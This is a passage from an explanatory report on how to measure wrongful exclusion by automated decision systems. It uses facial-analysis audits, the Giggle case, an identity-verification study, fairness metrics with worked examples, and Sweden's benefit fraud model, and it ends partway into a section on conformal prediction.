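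Because the European photographs were generally better, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the photographs were of consistent quality. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This is good evidence that photograph quality is not the whole explanation, but the comparison included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and no errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. The researchers also cautioned that skin tone itself may not be the cause, because the programs may have learned from too few examples of the facial shapes or styles of dress common among darker-skinned women.

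In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the programs again on the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered did much worse. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. For Kairos, a smaller facial-recognition company, the rates were 6.60% and 22.50%. If the mix of faces was unchanged, Kairos's average error rate for everyone other than darker-skinned women was only about 2.3%.

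Later tests suggest that public audits improve the software they cover, but that the improvement is less reliable on data outside the original test. *Saving Face* (2020) found notably larger gaps between groups in Clarifai's gender classifier, which nobody had publicly audited, than in its competitors' classifiers. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that Amazon's program was now at least 96.7% accurate for every group of parliamentarians in the original test. On another set of photographs, its accuracy was 92.9% for African-American women and at least 97.9% for each of the other groups. Companies may have tuned their programs to the public test, or the second set may have been harder.

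### Kairos and the women-only app Giggle

In 2020 Giggle, an Australian social network for women, began using Kairos software to decide whom to admit. A new user took a selfie, and the software judged whether the person looked female. In a later discrimination case, *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)*, the trial judge, Bromwich (2024), recorded that the software purportedly detected gender with "94% accuracy". Sall Grover, the app's founder, testified that she chose that level because it reduced the chance of refusing women with poor photographs while still keeping out most men.

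The 94% was probably a threshold, because an operator can choose a threshold but not an accuracy. Business Insider's *A social media app just for 'females' intentionally excludes trans women* (2022) supports this reading. It reported that, according to Giggle, the app admitted anyone Kairos classified as female with 95% certainty. Kairos's overall accuracy in the 2019 audit happened to be close to these figures, at 93.4%, so a reader could easily have mistaken the threshold for the accuracy. Neither showed how often the software refused darker-skinned women.

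A high threshold could have made the gap worse. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but fell as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. At a threshold of 0.94, a program with scores like these would reject some darker-skinned women it had correctly labelled as female. Kairos's scores may have followed a different pattern.

The complaints about the software concerned women of colour. Business Insider described app-store reviews claiming that Giggle excluded Black women and looked for "euro-centric facial features", and quoted critics making similar points. It did not identify any woman of colour whom the app had refused. Grover denied that the software kept women of colour out, saying that women of every race were on Giggle. That was probably true, but it does not refute the complaint, because even at the 22.5% error rate from the 2019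 audit, more than three-quarters of darker-skinned women would have got in.

That rate may not apply to Giggle. Kairos said it had improved its algorithm after the audit, and selfies differ from official portraits. The app also invited people to try again after a refusal. The software would probably have trouble with the same face again, so the share of darker-skinned women who failed twice would probably be higher than the 5% expected if each attempt had an independent 22.5% chance of failure.

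Giggle was poorly placed to detect wrongful refusals. Bromwich recorded that the company was not notified when the software refused someone. Grover and her helpers reviewed photographs by hand, but only those of people the software had accepted, so they could find only false inclusions. A refused woman could email the company, but Grover testified that Giggle at times received hundreds or thousands of emails from "males", mostly abuse, and routinely deleted them or left them unread.

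The Kairos software accepted a selfie from Roxanne Tickle, the transgender woman who sued Giggle, in February 2021, and she used the app for several months. Grover later looked at the same selfie, decided it showed a man and blocked her, most likely in September 2021. Lauren Perry, a technology policy specialist in Sydney, told the legal magazine LSJ that the discrimination came from the human reviewer, not from the facial recognition. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 166* can give a different impression since, according to its title, Giggle used AI to determine users' gender, "allegedly excluding transgender women".

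Bromwich found that Giggle had indirectly discriminated against Tickle and awarded her A$10,000. On appeal, three judges instead found two instances of direct discrimination and doubled the award (Federal Court of Australia, summary of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, 2026). In September 2026, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Nieuwoudt, *High Court Rejects Sall Grover's Final Appeal In Giggle v Tickle*, 2026).

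Whether the block was also a false exclusion depends on who was eligible. Giggle's terms required users to be female. Tickle's birth certificate records her as female, but Grover counted people as female only if they were female at birth. An operator has to decide who is eligible before it can calculate any error rate. The *Gender Shades* photographs could not have helped with that decision, because they were labelled only "male" or "female" and, as Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged, those labels did not address transgender identities.

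### Five identity checks and 3,991 people

A more recent study tested software much closer to an ordinary eligibility decision. Before paying a benefit or opening an account, many organisations ask people to prove their identity online with a selfie and a photo of an identity document. The software checks that the document is genuine, that the two faces match and that the selfie shows a live person. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of products from five vendors. The US General Services Administration, which buys technology and services for the federal government, recruited 3,991 people to test them.

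Participants used their own phones and went through all five checks in random order, without learning whether they had passed. They reported their own ethnicity, sex, age and skin tone. Staff reviewed the attempts by hand to keep fraudulent ones out of the results. An eligible person here is someone who is the person shown on the document, so the study's "false negative rate" is a false-exclusion rate. The researchers replaced the vendors' names with animal names.

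| Vendor | Genuine people refused | Range the study treated as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin, refused more often |
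| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

The best product refused one genuine person in ten, and Hedgehog refused more than half. These rates cover the whole process, including problems such as blurred photographs and rejected documents, which tests of face-matching algorithms alone leave out. Three of the five products used matching algorithms that the US standards agency, NIST, had tested, but an agency could not predict from a good NIST result how many real applicants would get through.

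The ranges come from a method designed for people who belong to several groups at once. The researchers randomly drew a new sample from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. They recalculated every group's refusal rate and noted the largest change in any group. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the 97.5th percentile of those largest changes as the margin for every group. Because the margin allows for the most variable group, comparing many groups at once should seldom produce a false alarm.

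This method can miss real differences. Rates for small groups vary most, which widens the margin for every group. Badger could refuse 7% of one group and 22% of another and still count as equitable, because the term means only that the researchers did not detect a difference larger than the margin.

For example, among the 576 darkest-skinned participants, only one of the five products, Dingo, had a refusal rate above its upper limit, but Fatima and colleagues note that Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger came close to theirs. The same people tested every product, so these four results are not independent, but together they are stronger evidence of a problem than a reader would infer from the "none" in the table.

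The study also compared each characteristic separately, so it cannot show, for instance, whether darker-skinned women had more trouble than darker-skinned men. It left out everyone who gave up before completing all five checks. Fatima and colleagues suggest that these people may have been less comfortable with the technology, in which case the true refusal rates would be higher.

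## Choosing a measure that shows wrongful exclusion

The identity-check study compared how often each product refused genuine people. An auditor using another fairness measure, such as how many people in each group passed or how many of the refusals were justified, might have reached a different verdict on the same decisions. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that tests welfare algorithms, observes that governments often prefer measures of how reliable a system's predictions are, while civil rights groups often prefer measures of which groups bear the burden.

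### Six measures of the same decisions

The table applies six measures to the invented benefit scheme, in which 80% of the applicants in each group are eligible.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Standard that requires equal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right decisions ÷ all decisions | 99.8% | 87.8% | equal accuracy |
| Selection rate | acceptances ÷ all applicants | 79.8% | 68.2% | demographic parity |
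| Share of acceptances that are right | right acceptances ÷ all acceptances | 99.95% | 99.7% | predictive parity for acceptances |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | false exclusions ÷ all refusals | 1% | 38% | predictive parity for refusals |
| False-exclusion rate | false exclusions ÷ all eligible people | 0.25% | 15% | equal opportunity |
| False-inclusion rate | false inclusions ÷ all ineligible people | 0.2% | 1% | equalized odds, together with equal opportunity |

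Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the last two standards. Equal opportunity requires that eligible people have the same chance of acceptance in every group:

Pr(accepted | eligible, group A) = Pr(accepted | eligible, group B)

In the invented scheme, the office accepts 99.75% of eligible people in one group and 85% in the other. It either accepts or refuses each eligible person, so equal acceptance rates mean equal false-exclusion rates. Equalized odds also requires equal acceptance rates for ineligible people. Hardt and colleagues offer the weaker standard, which covers only eligible people, for cases such as lending, where people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and the treatment of people who would default matters less.

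Calculating accuracy separately for each group shows a problem in group B, but not which kind of error causes it. Equal accuracy can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, half of them eligible. If the office's only mistakes are accepting 50 ineligible people in one group and refusing 50 eligible people in the other, its accuracy is 95% for both, but the false-exclusion rates are 0% and 10%.

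The share of acceptances that are correct is almost useless for detecting wrongful exclusion, because it leaves out everyone the office refused. The auditors in the earlier example had the same problem, since they could check only acceptances.

The share of refusals that are wrong does expose the problem, and it is the most useful figure for someone reviewing a refusal because it gives the chance that the refusal is a mistake. But it depends on how many ineligible people apply, as with E-Verify's refusals of noncitizens. If another 4,000 ineligible members of group B applied and the office rightly refused them all, the share would fall from 38% to 5%, even though an eligible member of the group would still have a 15% chance of refusal.

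According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, who must decide how to act on a prediction, while equal error rates may matter more to applicants, who must decide whether qualifying is worth the effort.

Equal opportunity is therefore the standard that corresponds most closely to wrongful exclusion, but it requires only that groups have equal rates of wrongful refusal, not low ones. The invented office could satisfy it by wrongly refusing 15% of group A's eligible members as well, raising that group's wrongful refusals from 196 to 11,760. Refusing everybody would also satisfy it. An audit should publish the rates themselves, not just whether they match.

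### Ratios, gaps and the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, is a rule of thumb from US discrimination law. It treats a group's selection rate as a warning if it is below 80% of the more successful group's rate. For the invented scheme, the ratio is 68.2% ÷ 79.8%, or 85%, so the office passes.

The office could pass with far worse results. To stay above 0.8, it has to accept at least 1,278 members of group B. If four of those accepted were ineligible, as now, the office could refuse 326 (20%) of the group's eligible members. If it accepted all 400 ineligible members, it could refuse 722 (45%) of the eligible ones.

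Hardt and colleagues make this criticism of demographic parity in general, because a decision-maker can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. The invented office would need to accept 233 more members of group B to equalise the selection rates. If it chose only ineligible people, the false-exclusion rate would remain 15%. The measure can also indicate a problem when nobody has been wrongly refused. If 80% of one group and 40% of another were eligible, a perfect classifier would have a selection-rate ratio of 0.5.

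Restricting the comparison to eligible people removes the false alarm, but the ratio of acceptance rates can still mislead. Eligible members of group B are 0.85 times as likely to be accepted as eligible members of group A, which sounds tolerable, but they are 60 times as likely to be refused. Both ratios describe the same 240 and 196 wrongful refusals. When most eligible people in both groups are accepted, the ratio of acceptance rates is usually close to one, even if one group is refused far more often.

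The absolute gap is 14.75 percentage points whether the office counts acceptances or refusals, and it shows the size of the harm more directly. At group A's rate, four eligible members of group B would have been wrongly refused, so the gap accounts for 236 of the 240 wrongful refusals. If another office wrongly refused 0.01% of eligible people in group A and 0.6% in group B, the ratio would again be 60, but the gap would be 0.59 points and affect about ten people. The ratio alone can therefore exaggerate a rare problem, but reporting only the gap can make a rare and very uneven problem look negligible.

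The law does not treat a disparity as conclusive either. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, summarise the usual three steps in a US case about disparate impact, meaning harm that falls unequally on groups whether or not anyone intended it:

1. The evidence has to show that the harm falls disproportionately on a protected group.
2. The organisation can then defend its policy as necessary for a legitimate purpose.
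3. Even a necessary policy is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

That was the position in January 2025. US appeals courts also disagree about whether a disparity must be large enough to matter in practice. According to a 2017 review that Auerbach and colleagues quote, three courts rejected such a requirement in employment cases and six accepted it.

### Why the measures conflict when base rates differ

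An operator may respond to an unequal error rate by pointing out that no system can satisfy every fairness standard. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a simple proof of one such conflict. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of its acceptances that are right, and *x* its false-exclusion rate. The false-inclusion rate then has to be:

false-inclusion rate = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × (1 − *x*)

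The formula follows from counting people. In a group of *N* applicants, *b* × *N* are eligible, and the office rightly accepts *b* × (1 − *x*) × *N* of them. For every right acceptance there are (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* wrong ones. Multiplying the number of right acceptances by this ratio gives the number of false inclusions, and dividing that by the (1 − *b*) × *N* ineligible people gives the false inclusion rate. For group B in the invented scheme, the rate is 4 × (4 ÷ 1,360) × 0.85, or 1%, as in the table.

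If *v* and *x* are the same in two groups but *b* differs, the false-inclusion rates must differ. Suppose groups C and D each have 1,000 applicants, with 800 eligible in C and 400 in D. The office can try to treat them equally in two ways.

| | C, equal error rates | D, equal error rates | C, equally reliable acceptances | D, equally reliable acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people wrongly refused | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
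| Ineligible people wrongly accepted | 20 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| False-exclusion rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False-inclusion rate | 10% | 10% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Acceptances that are right | 97.3% | 85.7% | 90% | 90% |
| Refusals that are wrong | 30.8% | 6.9% | 40% | 6.7% |

When the error rates are equal, an accepted applicant is less likely to be eligible in group D than in group C, because a larger share of group D's applicants are ineligible. If accepted applicants are instead equally likely to be eligible in both groups, an ineligible applicant is six times as likely to be accepted in group C as in group D.

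The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the classifier never makes a mistake. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* adds a less demanding exception, a system that makes no false inclusions. If the office accepted only eligible people and wrongly refused 10% of the eligible people in each group, every acceptance would be right and both error rates would be the same across groups. Still, 29% of refusals would be wrong in group C, compared with 6% in group D.

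Chouldechova's proof explained a public dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Both statements were true. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended.

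Replacing eligibility with reoffending and acceptance with a high-risk label in the formula shows how much of the disparity these base rates account for. If high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups, and the program gave them to the same share of reoffenders in each, the rate of wrongful high-risk labels would be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at least partly because the program labeled a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended as high-risk.

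Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in 2016, as both Chouldechova and Hardt and colleagues report. A score is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten people who score 0.9 turn out to be eligible. When a score is calibrated in every group, the average score of eligible people, the average score of ineligible people, or both will generally differ between groups. The exceptions are again equal base rates and perfect prediction.

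A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate. Let *m* be the average score of the group's eligible members and *n* that of its ineligible members:

*b* = *b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *n*

Rearranging gives *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) = *n* ÷ (1 − *m*). If two groups have the same *m* and *n*, they must also have the same *b*, unless prediction is perfect (*m* is 1 and *n* is 0). If eligible people average 0.9 in both group C and group D, ineligible people must average 0.40 in C and 0.07 in D.

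Operators sometimes suggest that these results excuse more than they do. The results don't excuse the invented office, because its two groups have the same base rate. They also don't show that false-exclusion rates have to differ. In the right-hand half of the table, acceptances are equally reliable and the false-exclusion rate is 10% in both groups, so only the false-inclusion rates differ. This combination is mathematically possible, although an operator's data may not be good enough to achieve it.

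The unavoidable difference may also be small. If the base rates were 80% and 75%, and in both groups 99% of acceptances were correct and the false-exclusion rate was 5%, the false-inclusion rates would be 3.8% and 2.9%. An operator that attributes a large gap to the impossibility results should be able to use its own base rates to show that those results account for a gap of that size.

### Whether an error gap shows a biased rule

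Corbett-Davies and co-authors, quoted in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023), object to using error rates as evidence of discrimination. Groups usually differ in how their members' risks are distributed, so applying one threshold to everyone usually produces different error rates. A group's high error rate may mean that it faces a harsher threshold, or only that its members' risks are distributed differently.

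This can happen even when the base rates are equal. Suppose an office accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, and the scores are correct probabilities of eligibility.

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who score 0.95 | 800 | 640 |
| Other applicants | 200, who score 0.05 | 360, who score 0.45 |
| Eligible people | 770 | 770 |
| Eligible people refused | 10 | 162 |
| False-exclusion rate | 1.3% | 21% |

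The office applies the same rule to both groups, and everyone it refuses is more likely than not to be ineligible. Group F's false-exclusion rate is 16 times the other group's because many of its members score just below the threshold. The 15% rate for group B in the main example could have the same cause, so it does not prove that anyone set a harsher rule for the group. Hardt and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own measure, which uses only the decisions, the true answers and the groups. They prove that such statistics cannot always distinguish a fair process from an unfair one.

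But the eligible people in group F still go without the benefit. Chouldechova shows how to use error rates to calculate the harm when a decision leads to one of two penalties. Among people who deserve the lighter penalty, the average penalty differs between two groups by the difference between the penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' error rates. If the benefit is worth $500 a month, eligible people in group F lose an average of about $105 a month, and those in group E lose about $6. The calculation is the same whatever caused the error rates to differ.

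The objection is a convincing reason to be careful about assigning blame, but a much weaker reason to stop measuring false exclusion. An agency has to know who is losing money before it can decide whether the loss is avoidable.

Menghani and colleagues use an extreme case to argue that base rates cannot justify every gap. Everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending, everyone in another has a 49% chance, and a court labels anyone above 50% as high-risk. The court therefore wrongly labels everyone in the first group who would not have reoffended, and nobody in the second. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, but a two-point difference in risk seems a poor reason for a 100-point difference in error rates. Menghani and colleagues would accept the disparity if the risks were 99% and 1%.

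Their criterion limits the permitted gap to a multiple of the difference in risk. In the terms used here:

gap in false-exclusion rates ≤ λ × difference in average apparent risk

A person's apparent risk is the probability, given the available information, that they are ineligible. Among people who are in fact eligible, it averages 6.2% in group E and 15.5% in group F, a difference of 9.3 points. The gap in false-exclusion rates is 19.7 points, about 2.1 times as large, so it passes only if λ is at least 2.1. λ is the combined weight given to one error of each kind, divided by the weight given to unequal error rates. If λ is zero, no gap is acceptable, and if it is very high, almost any difference in risk justifies any gap. Choosing λ is still an ethical judgement, but an agency that uses the formula must state that judgement as a number that others can challenge.

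Poor data can also cause unequal error rates. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, shows that when a lender cannot measure people's ability to repay precisely, the best available score moves each person towards the average of their group, even if the lender never sees which group they belong to. In a simple version of the model:

expected score = *k* × true ability + (1 − *k*) × group average

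Here *k* is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. Suppose two applicants both have a true ability of 60, but the first comes from a group that averages 60 and the second from a group that averages 40. If *k* is 0.5, their expected scores are 60 and 50. If *k* is 0.9, they are 60 and 58. With the poorer data (*k* = 0.5) and a threshold of 55, the lender would typically accept the first applicant and refuse the second, although they are equally able to repay.

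Reich found the same pattern in a US Census survey. The model used people's assets, debts and income, but not their education, to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Among people who did pay, those with no more than a high-school education were less likely to be classed as creditworthy than those with more education, at every threshold.

Removing more information from the model would not solve this problem and could make it worse by increasing uncertainty. Reich proves that, when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, eligible people in the group with the lower average can have an equal chance of acceptance only if the group makes up a larger share of acceptances than of eligible people, or if the system's predictions are more accurate for it than for the other group. Collecting better data about that group is one way to meet the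 second condition. Hardt and colleagues likewise argue that equal opportunity gives operators a reason to improve their data, because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the group to the decision-maker.

Auerbach and colleagues propose a test of whether a gap is avoidable. An analyst uses half of the data to look for an algorithm that is fairer than the existing one and at least as accurate, and the other half to check that the improvement is not due to chance. The analyst repeats this with several random splits, so that nobody can report only the most convenient one. When the researchers applied the test to the hospital algorithm that had used patients' costs as a stand-in for their health, they found that the hospital could have made it much fairer without losing accuracy. Evidence that a gap was avoidable is stronger evidence against an algorithm than the gap alone, but outside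 critics can seldom get the data to run the test.

### The Swedish Social Insurance Agency's fraud model

Sweden pays parents who take time off work to look after a sick child. Its Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to score applicants for this benefit and sent those with high scores to investigators. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet tested whether the model treated different groups equally, as part of *Suspicion Machines*, their series on such systems.

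The agency had refused requests for data for three years, so the journalists obtained a dataset from its independent supervisory body, which had used it for a critical report in 2018. The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, and recorded whether investigators found a mistake in each application. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random sample made the analysis possible because it showed how often each group made mistakes when the model had not chosen whom to check.

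A false exclusion here is a flag on an applicant who made no mistake. The table gives the results as ratios between groups. A person has a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad.

| Comparison | Chance of a flag | Chance of a flag for people who made no mistake | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
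| No degree to degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The choice of measure changes which group appears to be at a disadvantage in three of the four comparisons. The model was worse on false exclusion for people with a foreign background, no degree or a low income. It was worse on predictive parity for people with a Swedish background, a degree or a high income, because flags on them were less often right. Women did worse than men on both measures.

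The ratios are large, but the absolute gaps are small. Lighthouse Reports assumed that the model had scored all 977,730 people who applied that year, which would mean the model flagged about 0.5% of them. At a ratio of 1.5, it would have flagged about 0.6% of women and 0.4% of men. If the four-fifths rule were applied to the chance of avoiding a flag, the ratio would be 0.998, which is almost perfect. Most applicants in every group were not flagged, but among applicants who made no mistake, women were still much more likely than men to face an investigation.

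The objection about thresholds matters here because the model flagged only the highest scores. If scores followed a bell curve, a group whose average was 0.15 standard deviations higher would be flagged about 1.5 times as often, and a difference of about 0.4 would make it three times as often. Modest differences in risk between groups could therefore account for some of the large ratios.

Differences in how often groups made mistakes do not seem to explain all of the differences in how often they were flagged. Lighthouse Reports also compared each group's share of the flags with its share of the people who had made mistakes in the random sample. All four disadvantaged groups had more than their share of flags. The extra flags on women are the hardest to defend, because women made mistakes no more often than men in the random sample and the flags on them were less reliable. But the sample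 contained only about 460 men and 590 women, too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points in how often they made mistakes.

The agency had designed its own fairness test after the 2018 report. It works as follows:

1. Compare each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people flagged. The group fails if its share has at least doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points.
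2. For a group that fails, compare its share of all flags with its share of the correct flags. A difference of more than 10 percentage points is a second failure.
3. If a group fails both comparisons, the agency's legal department decides whether to use the model anyway.

When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the test, only people with higher education failed the first comparison, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second, so the agency could have kept the model unchanged. The limits are very loose. Men made up 44% of the random sample, and their share of the flags could have fallen almost to 22% without failing. The model would then have flagged about three and a half women for every man.

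The test is even weaker for small groups. In the invented benefit scheme, group B makes up 2% of applicants and 3.1% of refusals. Its share rises by only 1.1 percentage points and does not double, so the group would pass the first comparison and nobody would look further. It would also pass the second, because a group that receives less than 10% of the flags cannot fail that comparison through wrongful flags, even if all of its flags are wrong.

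The agency did not dispute the journalists' calculations. Anders Viseth, the official responsible for the algorithm, argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency also said people entitled to a benefit receive it whether or not the system flags them, and that it defended the model as more accurate than random selection.

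The last claim may well be true, but it is about how many mistakes the model finds, not which people it wrongly flags. The claim that an investigation does no harm is weaker. The agency delayed payments during investigations, and the journalists described parents who could not pay for basic necessities. When the journalists asked why the agency had created a fairness test if an investigation was not a disadvantage, it replied only that this was "appropriate".

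The analysis has important limits. The data were seven years old when the journalists published their analysis, and the model may have changed since. The journalists never saw the model's code or the information it used, so they could not explain the disparities. The dataset also listed each characteristic separately, so they could not tell whether women with a foreign background fared worse than women overall or people with a foreign background overall. The agency held newer data that could have answered some of these questions, but refused to release them, saying they would help people cheat.

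Amnesty International (2024), which had reviewed the methods, called on the agency to stop using the system immediately. In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry, citing the Lighthouse Reports article in its letter to the agency (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency replied on 5 September that it had withdrawn the model just over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

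The agency did not concede that the model had been unfair. It told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI regulation. It also said it no longer needed the model because employers now report when parents are absent from work, which it expected to give relatively good accuracy. Reich recommends this kind of better information, since an absence record is direct evidence of whether a claim is correct. The agency has published no error rates by group, so it is unknown whether the change has narrowed the gaps between groups.

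Other Swedish agencies have similar gaps in their knowledge. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, and found that they seldom analyse the risk of ethnic discrimination in their own decisions. Some were unsure which methods data protection law allows them to use. In November 2026 IMY opened an inquiry into another of the seven, the Public Employment Service, which uses AI to assess what help jobseekers should receive. According to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), IMY will examine whether the system is lawful and whether the agency has told jobseekers about it.

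## Testing whether a confidence score means the same for every group

An official reviewing a refusal may see the applicant's confidence score but not the error rates for the applicant's group. If the score is 0.95, the official may assume that only one such refusal in 20 is a mistake, which is true if the score is calibrated. But a score can be calibrated for all applicants together and still greatly overstate the system's reliability for a small group.

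### Sorting cases by score

To test calibration, an auditor needs a sample of cases, including refusals, in which someone has established the truth. The test has four steps:

1. Sort the cases into bins by score, such as 0.80 to 0.90 and 0.90 to 1.00.
2. For each bin, calculate the average score and the share of people who proved eligible. If the score expresses confidence in a refusal, use the share who proved ineligible.
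3. Compare the two figures. If the score is calibrated, they are nearly equal in every bin.
4. Repeat the comparison for each group.

In the terms used here, the condition that Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) give in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* for calibration within groups is:

Pr(eligible | group *g*, score *r*) = *r*

Suppose the invented benefit office gives each of its 20,392 refusals one of three confidence scores. The total numbers of refusals and mistakes are the same as before.

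| Confidence in the refusal | Refusals in A | Refusals in B | Share right, everyone | Share right, A | Share right, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 280 | 120 | 75% | 89% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 3,700 | 300 | 95% | 98% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 15,776 | 216 | 99% | 99% | 77% |

For everyone together, the scores are almost exactly right. But when the office refuses a member of group B with a confidence of 0.95, it is wrong two times in five, although the score implies an error rate of one in 20. Auditors often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the score and the share of decisions that were correct, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Here it is 0.1 percentage points for everyone together, 1.1 for group A and 30 for group B.

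In this example, the score measures confidence that a refusal is correct, so overstated scores hide wrongful exclusion. If the score instead estimates how likely someone is to be eligible, scores that are too low wrongly exclude eligible people.

Small groups are again hard to test. A random sample of 1,000 refusals would include only about 15 from group B with a score of 0.95. If nine of those 15 were right, the Wilson interval would run from 36% to 80%. That interval is very wide but excludes 95%, so even a small sample can reveal a badly wrong score.

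### A lender's risk scores

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues tested calibration on about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025). The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same information, which did not include race or gender. The substitute was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's.

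The platform's own score probably had the same errors. Among borrowers charged the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. But the test covered only people who had received loans, and the platform had inferred their race and gender from their names and other details.

A second model that used race and gender was calibrated for every group, but US lending law forbids such a model. In a simulation, it raised the approval rate by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered it by 3 points for Black applicants. Correcting a score therefore does not always help a disadvantaged group.

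### Multicalibration and its cost in data

A score can be calibrated for a group and still exclude many of its eligible members. If the invented office gave every applicant in group B a score of 0.80, the group's base rate of eligibility, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for that group. With a threshold of 0.90, the office would refuse every eligible applicant in group B.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration to prevent this. It requires a score to be calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, in each of many overlapping groups. These can include any sufficiently large group that the system can identify from its data, such as members of group B who declare a low income. If nearly all of those people are eligible, the system can no longer give them the same 0.80 score as everyone else in B.

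Their algorithm starts with an existing set of scores. It looks for a group in which people with a particular score are eligible more or less often than the score implies, and adjusts those people's scores. It repeats this until every group is within the tolerance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrections barely reduce overall accuracy, measured by squared error.

The main cost is data. In their analysis, the number of cases needed is at most proportional to:

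log(number of groups) ÷ (tolerance^5.5 × smallest group's share^1.5)

Adding groups therefore raises the requirement only a little, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Reducing the smallest group's share from 10% to 2% multiplies it by 11.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how much data the best possible method needs in the worst case. Apart from slowly growing factors, the amount rises with the cube of 1 ÷ tolerance, compared with the square for ordinary calibration. Making the tolerance ten times as strict therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data, instead of 100 times. This cubic growth does not apply to a short, fixed list of groups, although each group added to the list may double the data needed.

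The error measure in that paper also weights each group's errors by the group's size. With a tolerance of 0.01, the scores for a group that makes up 2% of applicants could be off by an average of 50 percentage points. To keep group B's average error below 5 points, the office would need a tolerance of 0.001.

Checking an existing score can take less data than building a new one with subgroup guarantees. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin-cancer detection, reports that such guarantees usually require tens or even hundreds of thousands of samples. The paper uses a test that needs fewer samples and searches all the subgroups in the audit data.

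Another method, in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), sorts cases into "pockets" without using race or sex and compares groups within each pocket. In synthetic health data, it detected no overall error, but found that the score underpredicted illness in a pocket that contained a third of the data and in which Black patients were over-represented. A programme that used this score to admit the sickest patients could wrongly exclude some of them.

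None of these methods can protect a group that the data do not identify, such as the foster families on the Pennsylvania benefits website.

### Conformal prediction and its promised rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. It promises that the set will contain the true answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage, such as 95%. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, describe the standard method, which an eligibility office could apply as follows:

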